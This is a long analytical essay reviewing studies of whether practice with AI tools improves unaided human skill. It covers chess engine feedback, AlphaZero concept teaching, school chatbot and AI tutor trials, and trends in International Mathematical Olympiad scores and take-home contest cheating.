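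### Stronger and weaker players

Riedl and Bogert also estimated how the effect of feedback varies between players, using many decision trees to group similar ones. Each review was associated with a gain of 0.037 accuracy points among players rated above the median of 1575, and 0.021 among those below it. The strongest players gained most, and the weakest gained more than those in the middle. They conclude that access to AI feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players.

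The evidence that strong players gain more from reviews is weaker than the evidence that reviews have no average effect. The estimates for the stronger and weaker halves of players are not corrected for selection. If motivation explains the whole average gain, it may also explain why the gain looks larger among strong players, who are probably more motivated. The difference is also small. At 0.016 points per review, it would take about 60 reviews to widen the gap by one accuracy point. There is better evidence that strong players use reviews somewhat more and are more willing to review their losses.

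Other evidence suggests that weaker players gain more. Early chess computers helped players who were weaker than the machines, and weaker Go professionals improved more than stronger ones after engines arrived. Ben-Moshe and Genesove interpret the rise in drawn games after 2020 as a sign that lower-rated players improved more.

These results could all be right, because the ways of practising differ. A weak player needs no special skill to benefit from games against a chess computer, but has to understand a review to learn from it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that an engine's evaluation assumes a precise sequence of best moves, which is often too demanding for most players, especially non-experts. Being told that a position was winning is of little use to a beginner who would have gone wrong two moves later. The paper did not measure learning, so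 this is only a possible reason why weaker players might gain less from reviews.

### Variety of openings

If millions of people take advice from the same engine, they may all start to play alike. Riedl and Bogert looked for this in the openings that players chose. Players who had reviewed more games were slightly more likely to repeat an opening from their previous five games. In Riedl and Bogert's model, doubling the number of reviews raises the odds of a repeat by only about 3 per cent, although they state that 1 per cent more feedback makes a repeat about 4 per cent more likely.

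Like memorising sequences in Go, repeating an opening may make a player more accurate without making them better at chess in general.

Players with more reviews also had a narrower range of openings as a group. That could be because committed players settle on the same popular openings, so Riedl and Bogert looked for a natural experiment. They used the 42 major updates that Lichess released between late 2020 and mid-2023. They counted the 24 whose release notes contained the word "analysis" as related to AI feedback, and used the other 18 for comparison. They measured the variety of openings in the 15 days before and after each update.

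Variety rose by 0.12 on the study's scale after the unrelated updates, a change that could be due to chance. The change after the feedback-related updates was 0.28 lower, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Variety therefore fell by 0.16 after the feedback-related updates, but nearly half of the 0.28 difference comes from the rise after the unrelated ones.

The updates came 22 days apart on average, but each comparison covers 30 days. The days after one update must often be the days before another, so the 42 comparisons are not independent. Some updates whose release notes mention analysis may also have been minor fixes that nobody noticed. The equation includes the date and type of each update but not the number of reviews players requested, so it cannot show that feedback caused the change.

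Less variety in openings does not necessarily harm skill either. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that players may have dropped inferior openings as they learned. Professional Go players began to leave known sequences earlier after superhuman programs arrived, so practice with a common engine does not always make play more uniform.

### Lessons, puzzles and other habits

*Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, published in Psychological Science in July 2026, compares playing with deliberate practice, meaning structured activities intended to improve performance. It uses time-stamped records of 44,213 Chess.com players, so it does not rely on self-report. Players spent more than 90 per cent of their time on games, but deliberate practice was 3.61 times as efficient at improving ratings.

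The ratio covers all deliberate practice, so it does not isolate engine feedback, and a selection effect could account for part of it. Even if the ratio is right, it applies to a small amount of study added to a lot of play, so someone who replaced all their games with exercises might not improve 3.61 times as fast.

Puzzles are the other common form of online practice. The site picks each one to suit the player's level and then checks the answer. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on 1.5 billion attempts by 3.1 million Chess.com users in one year, an average of 490 each, and reports signs that people get better at puzzles with experience. But a higher puzzle rating does not show that somebody plays better, because the site rates puzzles separately from games, and in a game nobody tells the player when there is a winning move to find.

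Some habits predict improvement even without data on engine use. Meireles, Mendes-Neves and Mendes-Moreira, in *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess*, followed about 820 Lichess players from 2013 to 2015 and tried to identify the fast learners from how they played. Given one fast learner and one other player, their model ranked the fast learner higher 78 per cent of the time. The most useful predictors were the strength of a player's opponents relative to the player's own and how quickly the player reached a winning position in games they went on to win.

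The second of these clues is close to a measure of skill, so it is weak evidence of what causes learning. The choice of opponents is a possible confounder, since people who seek well-matched opponents may also tend to review their games. A chess site could avoid such differences by choosing at random who gets feedback, as researchers did in a chess-club experiment that INSEAD Knowledge describes.

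## Randomised experiments on practice with AI

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who gets the AI. If the invented chess site had tossed a coin for each player to decide who got its useless feedback, both groups would have had about the same number of motivated players, and the feedback would have shown no effect.

A randomised experiment can only compare the groups it includes. If every group gets some form of AI, the experiment can show which form works better, but not whether any of them beats practising without AI. The main randomised experiment on chess has this limitation.

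### A button that shows the best move

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) gave 216 chess-club members 12 weeks of training at home. All had trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger, according to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, a summary by the teaching blogger Glessmer (2026). Their coaches reminded them to practise, and they earned $10 plus bonuses of up to $150. Hamsa Bastani told her business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that the team chose chess partly because chatbots change too fast for anyone to study their long-term effects.

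The students played against an engine set to their own level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the program alerted the student that there was a best move but did not show it. After the student moved, the program either confirmed the move was right or showed the one the student had missed and explained why it mattered. Everyone received these alerts. Some students, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation whenever they wanted. Poulidis's project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the button as the only difference between the two groups.

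After 12 weeks, students who had only the alerts had improved by 64 per cent in tests without AI, and students who also had the button had improved by 30 per cent.

The percentages are gains relative to the students' performance at the start, not increases in chess rating. A 64 per cent rise in rating would take a player from 1500 to 2460, close to grandmaster level. If a student found the best move in 25 of 100 test positions before the training, a gain of 64 per cent would take her to 41 positions and a gain of 30 per cent to about 33. For a student who started at 50 positions, the same percentages would mean 82 and 65. The figures show which group learned more, but not how many extra games a student would win at a tournament.

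A test on the day the training ends could also exaggerate the difference, because students who have just lost access to the button may play badly until they get used to deciding alone. The researchers tested the students again weeks later, and the difference persisted.

### Why the button did harm

Poulidis and colleagues think the button replaced effort that would have taught the students something. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis writes that students with the button asked for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 in the last, or one every three or four moves. They did better than the other group in training games at first, but the other group gradually improved and had caught up by the end.

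Both groups saw many best moves, since the alerts also ended with the right answer. But after an alert, students had to search for a move and choose one before finding out whether it was right, whereas students with the button could see the answer before searching.

Poulidis and colleagues also found that the losses came from requests for help with positions that were difficult for the student but within reach. Requests about very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This fits the explanation, because a student loses little by being shown a move she would have seen at once or would never have found.

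But only access to the button was randomised, and each student decided when to press it. A student who asks for the answer to a position he could have solved may be bored or tired that week, and would perhaps have learned less anyway. The analysis of how students used the button can therefore suffer from a selection effect, even though the comparison between the two groups does not.

Students with the button gained less partly because they played 24 per cent fewer training games. Many reported that using the button made them feel they had accomplished less. If learning were proportional to the number of games, the missing games would have cut the 64 per cent gain to about 49 per cent, and the remaining 19 points of the gap would come from learning less in each game. Learning usually slows as practice accumulates, so the missing games probably account for less of the gap than this calculation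 suggests.

The platform's leaderboard may have encouraged students to press the button. It ranked them partly on performance, and revealing a move is the easiest way to perform well in a training game.

Skill did not protect students, since beginners and advanced players both overused the help. Motivated students, whom Poulidis defines as those who spent more hours per week on chess before the study, lost much less. That might be because they used the help more sensibly. They might also have practised more outside the training platform, so its badly designed button affected a smaller share of their practice.

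### No comparison with ordinary practice

Both groups in the chess-club trial trained with AI, so the gap between 64 and 30 per cent shows which of two ways of using it worked better. The researchers also compared their students with club members outside the trial, who had no access to the platform. According to Glessmer, students with either version of the platform learned more than those without it.

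That comparison was not randomised. The people on the platform had agreed to 12 weeks of extra training, with reminders from their coaches and money at stake. They would probably have improved more than the others even if they had spent the time playing each other instead. A third group, which played the same engine for the same number of weeks with no alerts and no button, would have shown whether the tips helped. When the researchers asked students who had the button what kind of training they would choose in future, 40 per cent chose training with no tips, the most popular answer.

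Even that group would have practised with a chess engine, as everyone in the trial did. To compare practice with AI to practice without it, the researchers would have needed to pay some students to play against people.

### Four grandmasters and ideas from AlphaZero

The chess-club students learned moves that any decent engine can find. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of finding ideas in AlphaZero that humans did not know and teaching them to four current or former world champions.

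AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in this list, which they could write as a vector v. To find one, they took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero had chosen and a worse sequence that it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ be the network's numbers at some step of the chosen sequence and z⁻ its numbers at the same step of the rejected one. They then searched for the simplest v (the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero) for which

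v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Whatever v represents must be at least as strongly present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose as in the plan it rejected.

This produces many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers first tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions in which the idea applied. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns in human games accounted for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

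One surviving idea appears in a position from the study where the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move looks harmless, but it weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles drawn from three or four ideas. He then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without explanation in words. Finally, he tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

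| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters did better afterwards, and their combined success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 extra puzzles give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the margin of error puts it between roughly 0.2 and 1.5 puzzles.

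The bigger difficulty is that the study had no control group to solve the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers to the first. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, so they couldn't save easier ones for the end, but with a dozen puzzles per set, one player's second set could easily be less difficult by chance. Grandmaster 1, who gained most, scored zero on the first set, so part of the gain may be a recovery from bad luck, as with the reviewed losses on Lichess. Schut and colleagues also mention that the grandmasters may have simply learned to look for strange moves, which helps less in a tournament than in puzzles that all have strange solutions.

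The researchers used the design that would have settled this only on the machine. When they taught a weaker version of AlphaZero, it learned more from positions chosen for an idea than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could have split the grandmasters' puzzles in the same way, but with four players who each had little time, they preferred to test more ideas. They describe the result as a proof of concept, which is fair, because it shows that the best players in the world can apply something from AlphaZero to positions they have not seen, at least soon after the lesson.

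### School mathematics with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) included a group without AI. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023, in about fifty classrooms across three year groups. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the semester's mathematics.

Each session began with an ordinary lesson. The students then practised on assigned problems, one group with textbooks and notes, one with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT, and one with a version called GPT Tutor. Teachers had written instructions for GPT Tutor that made it give hints in steps and withhold the answer. Everyone then took an exam on problems of the same type, without laptops, books or notes.

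| | Practice, compared with textbook group | Exam without AI, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

These are percentages of the textbook group's score. If that group averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the plain-chatbot group averaged about 50. The GPT Tutor group scored 127 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice. Its average cannot have exceeded full marks, so the textbook group must have scored below 45 per cent, which means the practice problems were hard for students working alone.

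Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that most students with the plain chatbot just asked it for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time, and students copied its mistakes along with its correct answers.

Unlike GPT Tutor, the plain chatbot gave away answers, and many of them were wrong. The researchers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions. Some of the 17 per cent loss may therefore come from learning wrong methods, and a current model that solves school problems reliably would not cause that part of it. But the chess-club trial suggests that correcting the errors would not remove the problem, because students who could ask an engine for excellent moves still learned less.

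GPT Tutor more than doubled the students' practice scores but didn't improve their exam results. Anyone judging it by the practice sessions, including the students, would have thought it a great success. The exam took place in the same session, an hour or so after the lecture, so the trial doesn't show what the students remembered a month later.

### Giving up sooner

The harm can appear within minutes, not just over a school term. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on mathematical reasoning and one on reading comprehension. Some people worked with an AI assistant and others without one, and then everyone continued alone. After about ten minutes with the assistant, people did worse on their own than those who had worked without it, and were more likely to give up on a problem.

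Glessmer doubts that this result shows much about learning. The participants earned about $3 however long they took, so they had a reason to hurry. They had worked through about a dozen questions with the AI when they lost access to it without warning, and they knew that wrong answers and skipped questions carried no penalty. Glessmer writes that she would not have been motivated either. Random assignment guarantees that the AI caused the difference between the groups, but that difference may not be one of skill. People who skip a fraction problem in a $3 study may be able to solve it, and may do so when an exam depends on it.

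Chess-club members had more reason to try, and they also learned less when they could get the answer on request. The persistence experiments make it more plausible that getting easy answers, even briefly, changes how hard people work afterwards. They are weak evidence that anyone's ability declined, and their follow-up was too short to show whether the effect lasts.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles that varied the price of help from a simulated AI. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone than those who had not. That comparison is less useful, since people who find logic puzzles hard will ask more often and also score lower later. A fair estimate requires comparing people who had cheap help with people who had expensive help, whether or not they used it. The price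 is a better instrument than the ones Riedl and Bogert had on Lichess, because the researchers set it.

### Asking for answers and thinking aloud

In the trials with chatbots, students could type what they liked, and some used the chatbot well. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, looked at what people typed. Adults who did not consider themselves skilled players solved endgame positions in Connect Four or Othello with an AI coach, then similar positions without it. The coached groups had 139 people for Connect Four and 111 for Othello.

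To make the coach's advice equally good for everybody, the researchers secretly gave it the best next move each time. It could explain, comment or just give the move, depending on what the player asked for. People who told the coach what they saw and what they were planning tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of +0.36, on a scale from −1 to +1), while people who asked what to play tended to do worse (−0.22). Explanations of the position from the coach also went with better results later, and being told the next move went with worse ones.

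These correlations are modest. Squared, they show that thinking aloud accounts for about 13 per cent of the differences between people, and asking directly for about 5 per cent. Players also chose for themselves whether to do either. A player who can describe a plan in words probably has one, and would probably have done well without a coach. Li and colleagues recorded each player's first move, before the coach was available, to adjust for this, but a single move is a rough measure of ability. Researchers could test whether thinking aloud helps by telling a randomly chosen half of the players to do it.

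### Practice that raised unaided skill

At least one trial has found that easy help improved learning. Adults practised writing cover letters, some with an AI tool and some on their own, and took a writing test without AI a day later. Those who had used the tool improved more, although they had spent less time practising and typed less. In a follow-up experiment, people who only read an AI-written letter, and could not edit it, did as well as people who had used the tool.

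Effort alone does not explain this result. The likely explanation is that recognising a good cover letter is easier than writing one without an example. Someone who has never seen a good letter can practise for an hour and repeat the same faults, while someone who reads one learns at once what belongs in the first paragraph. People practising alone in this experiment had no example to copy. In the Turkish trial, the textbook group had notes and a teacher's worked examples, so the chatbot's answers gave the other students little extra.

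The chess-club trial also fits this explanation. Both groups got the same kind of examples, the engine's moves with explanations, and the button only let one group see them sooner. By contrast, AlphaZero's continuations, like the model cover letter, showed the grandmasters something they could not have found in a book.

The cover-letter result still depends on how similar the test letter was to the practice letters. If they were similar, people could score well by reusing the example's structure and phrases, much as chess players reuse memorised openings. That helps a job applicant but may not make anyone better at writing an essay.

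AI can also choose what students practise without helping them do it. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a trial in which two groups of students had the same AI tutor, but for one group the software also ordered the problems to suit each student. That group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. The gain was small but required no extra teaching time. Because both groups had the tutor, the trial did not measure the benefit of the tutor itself.

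### AI tutors in ordinary classrooms

Three larger trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors under everyday conditions, with very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger students gained most, as stronger chess players seemed to on Lichess.

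Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the exercises on Khan Academy, a free learning site, with an AI tutor added. Students seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small, about the same as the site produces without it. We can learn a good deal from this result about what happens when a school makes a tutor available and leaves its use up to students, but almost nothing about how the tutor would affect a student who did use it.

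*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same US university course that had access to an AI tutor with sections that did not, across 30 instructors. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the sections with access.

Final grades measure unaided skill less directly than an exam without AI, because they usually combine exams with coursework. The lower grades could therefore reflect weaker coursework, weaker unaided skill or both.

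The trials differ in country, age, subject and tutor, and any of these could explain why the results disagree. Another possible explanation, which fits the smaller experiments, is who controlled the use of the tutor. In Sierra Leone a teacher decided when and how the class used it. In Tennessee and in the chess clubs' button group the student decided, and the students in Tennessee hardly used the help while the chess players used too much.

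### What separates the good results from the bad

Students usually learned less when they could get a finished answer before trying. This happened to the chess-club members with the button, the students with the plain chatbot in Turkey and, within minutes, the people in the persistence experiments. The harm disappeared when the AI held back the answer until the student had tried, as the chess alerts did, or gave only hints, as GPT Tutor did. It is less clear that these students learned more than they would have from good ordinary teaching. GPT Tutor's students did no better in the exam than those with textbooks, and the experiment with the chess alerts had no comparable group. Liu and colleagues found lower grades, which is another reason not to assume that an AI tutor helps.

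The cover letters are the main exception, and they suggest that the value of effort depends on what the learner has already seen. Finished answers seem to help learners who have no other way to see what a good one looks like, but get in the way once learners have seen enough examples and need to produce answers themselves. This would also explain why professionals gained from engines when they could check their own ideas, but not from published AlphaGo games alone. The rule is a guess from a few trials. Researchers could test it by giving beginners and intermediate learners the same finished solutions and seeing whether only the beginners gain.

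The delay before the test also matters. Participants were tested immediately in the persistence experiments, within the session in the Turkish trial, and a day later in the cover-letter experiment. The chess trial tested students at the end and again weeks later. An immediate test can understate what the AI group learned, because losing the tool surprises them. It can also overstate the benefit of methods that leave people with little beyond short-term memory. *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch* describes an experiment that avoids both problems. Students learned about AI and machine learning either with ChatGPT or by traditional study, and took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group remembered less. Together with the chess follow-up, this makes it unlikely that the harm from easy answers is only the shock of working alone again.

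Nobody has tested the benefits over such a long period. A day is too short to know whether the cover-letter writers kept what they had learned.

### Why trials on students say little about champions

The claim that practice with AI raises skill usually starts with champions, but hardly any of these trials include people near that level. The subjects are schoolchildren, undergraduates, adults paid to do puzzles, and club players with a year or more of training. The only exceptions are the four grandmasters, who were not randomly assigned.

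This is partly a matter of arithmetic. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, by the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. For a difference of 0.4 this is about 100 people, roughly the size of each group in the chess-club trial. For a difference of 0.15, like the one from reordering problems, it is about 700 people in each group. Testing everybody before the training as well as after it reduces the number, because the researchers can then subtract what each person could already do. If the first test predicts the second well, with a correlation of 0.8, about 250 people per group would be enough. There are not 500 players anywhere near Carlsen's strength, and those who exist will not agree to give up their engines for a year because a coin came up tails.

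The other reason is that a champion and a student need different things from the machine. In the Turkish trial, the teacher and textbook already covered everything in the exam, so a student who relied on the chatbot lost practice and gained no knowledge that the school could not supply. A world champion can learn little that is new from books or coaches, and so has more to learn from an engine. Easy answers may harm a champion's effort just as much, but the new knowledge helps make up for the loss.

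Champions also practise differently. Professionals usually work on a position before looking at the engine, because their next tournament opponent will exploit anything they only half understand. The chess-club members knew this too, and one told the researchers that the button "won't win me games against humans later on", but they still pressed it more each week. The most motivated members lost least, so professionals might lose very little. This is a guess, though, because nobody in the trial played for a living.

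The study comparing Korean Go players who had engines with players who had none during military service was not randomised, but it is still better evidence about professionals than any of these trials. It measured professionals themselves, over years, on positions from real games.

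## Mathematics contests and research: scores, cheating and changing exams

AI caught up with the best competitors in mathematics contests within about two years, as it did in professional Go. The most prestigious contest for school students is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in 1959. Each country sends up to six students under 20, who write full proofs for three problems a day over two days. Each problem is worth 7 marks, so the maximum score is 42.

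### When AI became good enough to practise with

In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six IMO problems, enough for a silver medal, but needed two or three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the company's Gemini Deep Think solved five in July 2025. The IMO's president confirmed its score of 35, according to Dawn. OpenAI also reported a gold-medal score for its own model on the same problems. Five students beat both systems with full marks.

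AI matched those students a year later. After the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a social network, announced that their models had scored 42, according to an AFP report in Estado de Minas, *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit answers by a deadline.

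Students could not practise with the gold-medal models of July 2025, because neither was available to the public. When researchers gave the same problems to public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, none scored more than 13 points, according to Tomorrow's World Today. A student needed 19 for a bronze medal. The contestants of July 2026 had therefore practised with AI of gold-medal standard for a year at most.

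Weaker models could have helped with easier problems before that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that Deep Think had already solved a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad by May 2025, so the IMO result was a smaller advance than it seemed. As in chess, students far below the top probably had a useful machine earlier than the best contestants did.

### Twelve years of IMO scores

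One might look for an effect of AI in the IMO's published scores. The figures up to 2025 in this table come from the IMO's *Results*, with mean scores calculated from the share of available marks that contestants won. The 2026 cut-offs come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | Contestants | Gold cut-off | Silver cut-off | Bronze cut-off | Mean score | Share with a medal |
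|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 577 | 26 | 19 | 14 | 13.0 | 49% |
| 2016 | 602 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 14.8 | 47% |
| 2017 | 615 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 14.6 | 47% |
| 2018 | 594 | 31 | 25 | 16 | 15.5 | 49% |
| 2019 | 621 | 31 | 24 | 17 | 15.9 | 49% |
| 2020 | 616 | 31 | 24 | 15 | 15.5 | 51% |
| 2021 | 619 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 11.6 | 49% |
| 2022 | 589 | 34 | 29 | 23 | 20.3 | 48% |
| 2023 | 618 | 32 | 25 | 18 | 17.7 | 51% |
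| 2024 | 609 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 16.0 | 54% |
| 2025 | 630 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 18.4 | 51% |
| 2026 | 666 | 29 | 23 | 16 | median 16 | 52% |

The mean rose from 11.6 in 2021 to 20.3 in 2022 because the 2022 problems were easier. No training method could have produced that rise in a year. Between 2015 and 2025 the mean moved up or down by an average of 2.3 marks a year, so a real improvement of one mark from practice with AI would not be detectable among these changes.

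All three medal cut-offs fell in 2026, after the first year in which students could have practised with AI of gold-medal standard. The median score fell from 19 in 2025 to 16 in 2026. This does not mean that AI made contestants worse, because the median was also 16 in 2024 and the 2025 exam was unusual. Epoch AI describes the 2025 problems as lopsided, with only one hard one. A student who solved all the others scored 35, which became the gold cut-off.

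A member of the 2026 British team won gold with 29 marks, solving four problems completely and getting one mark on another. The same score would have earned silver in 2022 and 2025, and gold in 2015, when the cutoff was 26.

### Medals by rank

The number of medals cannot be used to measure improvement either. Under the IMO's regulations, no more than half the contestants may win medals unless two-thirds of the jury of national team leaders agree. Gold, silver and bronze medals must be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve should win gold, however well the contestants perform that year.

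Myers's *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026) reconstructs the options each jury had. In 2026 half the field was 333 students, but 36 students tied on 16 marks, in places 314 to 349 (confirmed in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*). The jury could therefore award either 313 medals or 349. It chose 349, giving 55 golds, 105 silvers and 189 bronzes.

Medals, like Elo ratings, only compare contestants with each other. If every contestant had scored two more marks, the cut-offs would have risen by two and almost the same people would have won the same medals. Cut-offs rise when students get better, but they also rise when the problems get easier, and nobody can tell from a cut-off which happened.

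Marking adds a smaller uncertainty. National team leaders present their students' work to officials called coordinators, and the two sides agree on a mark. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who blogs as vEnhance, writes that people jokingly compare these meetings to a trial, though they are friendlier than that. A 2024 problem he coordinated, about a snail called Turbo, shook up the team rankings. The US beat China by two points that year, so a single problem that suited one team better could decide the order.

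### Five perfect scores and then seven

Full marks seem a firmer measure, because the maximum is 42 points every year. Peng reported in the South China Morning Post that one of 609 contestants got full marks in 2024. Five of 630 did so in 2025 and seven of 666 in 2026. That is a sevenfold rise in two years, but it starts from a single contestant.

The rise from five perfect scores in 2025 to seven in 2026 could be chance. If students in both years had been equally likely to get full marks, seven or more of the twelve perfect scores would have come from 2026 about 42 per cent of the time, since 51 per cent of the contestants took part that year. By the usual standard, the difference would have been statistically significant only if about 16 or more students had got full marks in 2026.

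Even 16 perfect scores might only mean that the hardest problem was easier than usual. In 1987, when no contestant had a computer that could write a proof, the gold cut-off was a perfect 42, and 22 of the 237 contestants, nearly one in ten, reached it.

The rise from one to five is larger than the rise from five to seven, and it happened before any student could use a model that wins gold. Having more contestants tends by itself to raise the best score, but this explains little here because each country still sends at most six. The field grew mainly because more countries took part. The 117 teams in 2026 were a record, according to the MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

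### No engine for old proofs

Researchers have compared Go and chess players from different periods by having one engine grade all their moves. Mathematics has no equivalent yet. Complete, correct proofs from 1987 and 2026 would both earn full marks, even if one student had a harder problem.

Olympiad trainers rate the difficulty of problems, and the scale Epoch AI uses puts a medium-hard problem at 30. But these ratings are people's judgements, and a problem seems easier once every trainer teaches the technique that solves it. An AI model's success rate over a thousand attempts at each year's problems would be a fixed standard, but it would only help if the problems that are hard for the model were also hard for seventeen-year-olds.

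Repeating the same exam would keep the difficulty constant, but the IMO publishes its problems and students practise on them. A national training camp could keep one set of problems secret and give it to each year's new students. A rise in the average over several years would then be unlikely to come from an easier exam, though it could still come from better students or better coaching.

Hong Kong offers a possible natural experiment. The US AI companies withhold their products from it, as Beckett Bradford, a high-school student in New York, mentions in an essay about AI and olympiads. If practice with these models helps, Hong Kong's results should fall behind those of similar places after 2025. But its students can use Chinese models, two of which scored 42 in 2026, and some surely get around the restriction. The IMO team also has only six members. Even in a comparison with all the other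 contestants, their average would have to differ by more than one standard deviation to be reliably detectable. No study so far has found an effect of practice with AI near that size among strong performers.

### Exams taken at home

AI has changed contests that students take without supervision. The clearest case is the Repêchage, a take-home test that could lead to a place on Canada's IMO team. According to Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, a perfect score became the cut-off for the first time. The organisers then discontinued the test over concerns about cheating.

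Bradford writes that performance in supervised contests has hardly changed, so the Repêchage results do not show that Canadian students have become much better at mathematics. Unlike students in supervised contests, those who take the Repêchage at home can ask a chatbot.

A few cheats are enough to produce this result. Suppose 100 students take a home test for ten places. Twelve submit perfect solutions written by an AI, and two of the 88 honest students also get full marks. With 14 perfect papers for ten places, the cut-off is full marks, and a student who honestly solved all but the last part of the last problem is out. The jump in the cut-off is almost no evidence about the 88 honest students, who may be as good as the previous year's or slightly better.

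Bradford gives no figures for the Repêchage, and concern about cheating does not prove that anyone cheated. An unusually easy paper could also produce a perfect cut-off in a single year. But the organisers know what current models can do and have no way to check whose work they are marking, so the test cannot measure unaided skill, even in a year when nobody cheats.

The US system has a similar weakness. About 300,000 students a year take the American Mathematics Competitions, and the top scorers qualify for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour exam with 15 questions. Students have also been able to qualify through a talent search in which they write their solutions at home. To check that these students did their own work, organisers could ask those who qualify to explain a solution in person.

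Supervised contests in the US are no better than the IMO as a record of progress. The organisers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination have substantially changed its rules and qualifying scores since it began in 1983. The Putnam Competition, for university students in the US, Canada and Mexico, gives its main award to the five highest scorers, so the number of winners would stay the same even if every score doubled.

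The supervised results we have do not suggest that AI has had a large effect in either direction. The median IMO score was the same in 2026 as in 2024, but a slightly harder paper could have hidden an improvement of a mark or two.

### What students and trainers say they use AI for

Bradford takes university classes at NYU while still at school and knows many people who compete. He thinks AI has neither caused a cheating crisis in contests nor "massively enhanced students' abilities". He says students mostly use it in place of a search engine. When they are stuck, they ask a model about a topic or for solutions to old olympiad problems, some of which have no published solutions. Others use it to write up solutions and correct their grammar, and Bradford uses it to turn sketches into clean diagrams.

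Bradford also describes a use of AI that could teach something. He invented a problem, solved it in about forty minutes, and then gave it to GPT-6, which found a much cleaner solution by a different route in about three minutes. Because he had already worked on the problem, he could see what the better solution did that his own did not. Go professionals use engines in a similar way after a game, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas also tried the puzzles before they saw the answers.

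AI solutions are not always instructive. Bradford finds that they often take unexpected and sometimes roundabout approaches, and that models are poor at inventing good olympiad problems. A chess engine's best move is best whatever its style, but a correct four-page proof may teach a student nothing she could use in an exam, where she has an hour and a half per problem and no computer to check the algebra.

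His essay is informed but personal, and it contains no measurements. He writes that AI "has definitely changed how many students study", but that it has not meaningfully affected preparation for contests. Both could be true if students have swapped one way of looking things up for another, which seems to be what he means. He is sceptical about AI companies and recommends two articles that cast doubt on the industry's economic future, so he may be quicker to notice where AI has failed to help. But he has no product to sell, and he readily says that the best AI is now probably better than any individual at olympiad problems.

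He thinks that the promised personal tutors have had little effect on learning, and cites Khan Academy's chatbot as a tool that students seldom use. The Tennessee schools in the trial by Oreopoulos and Low had the same experience. Contest students might behave differently, because they study mathematics for pleasure and don't need a teacher to make them start.

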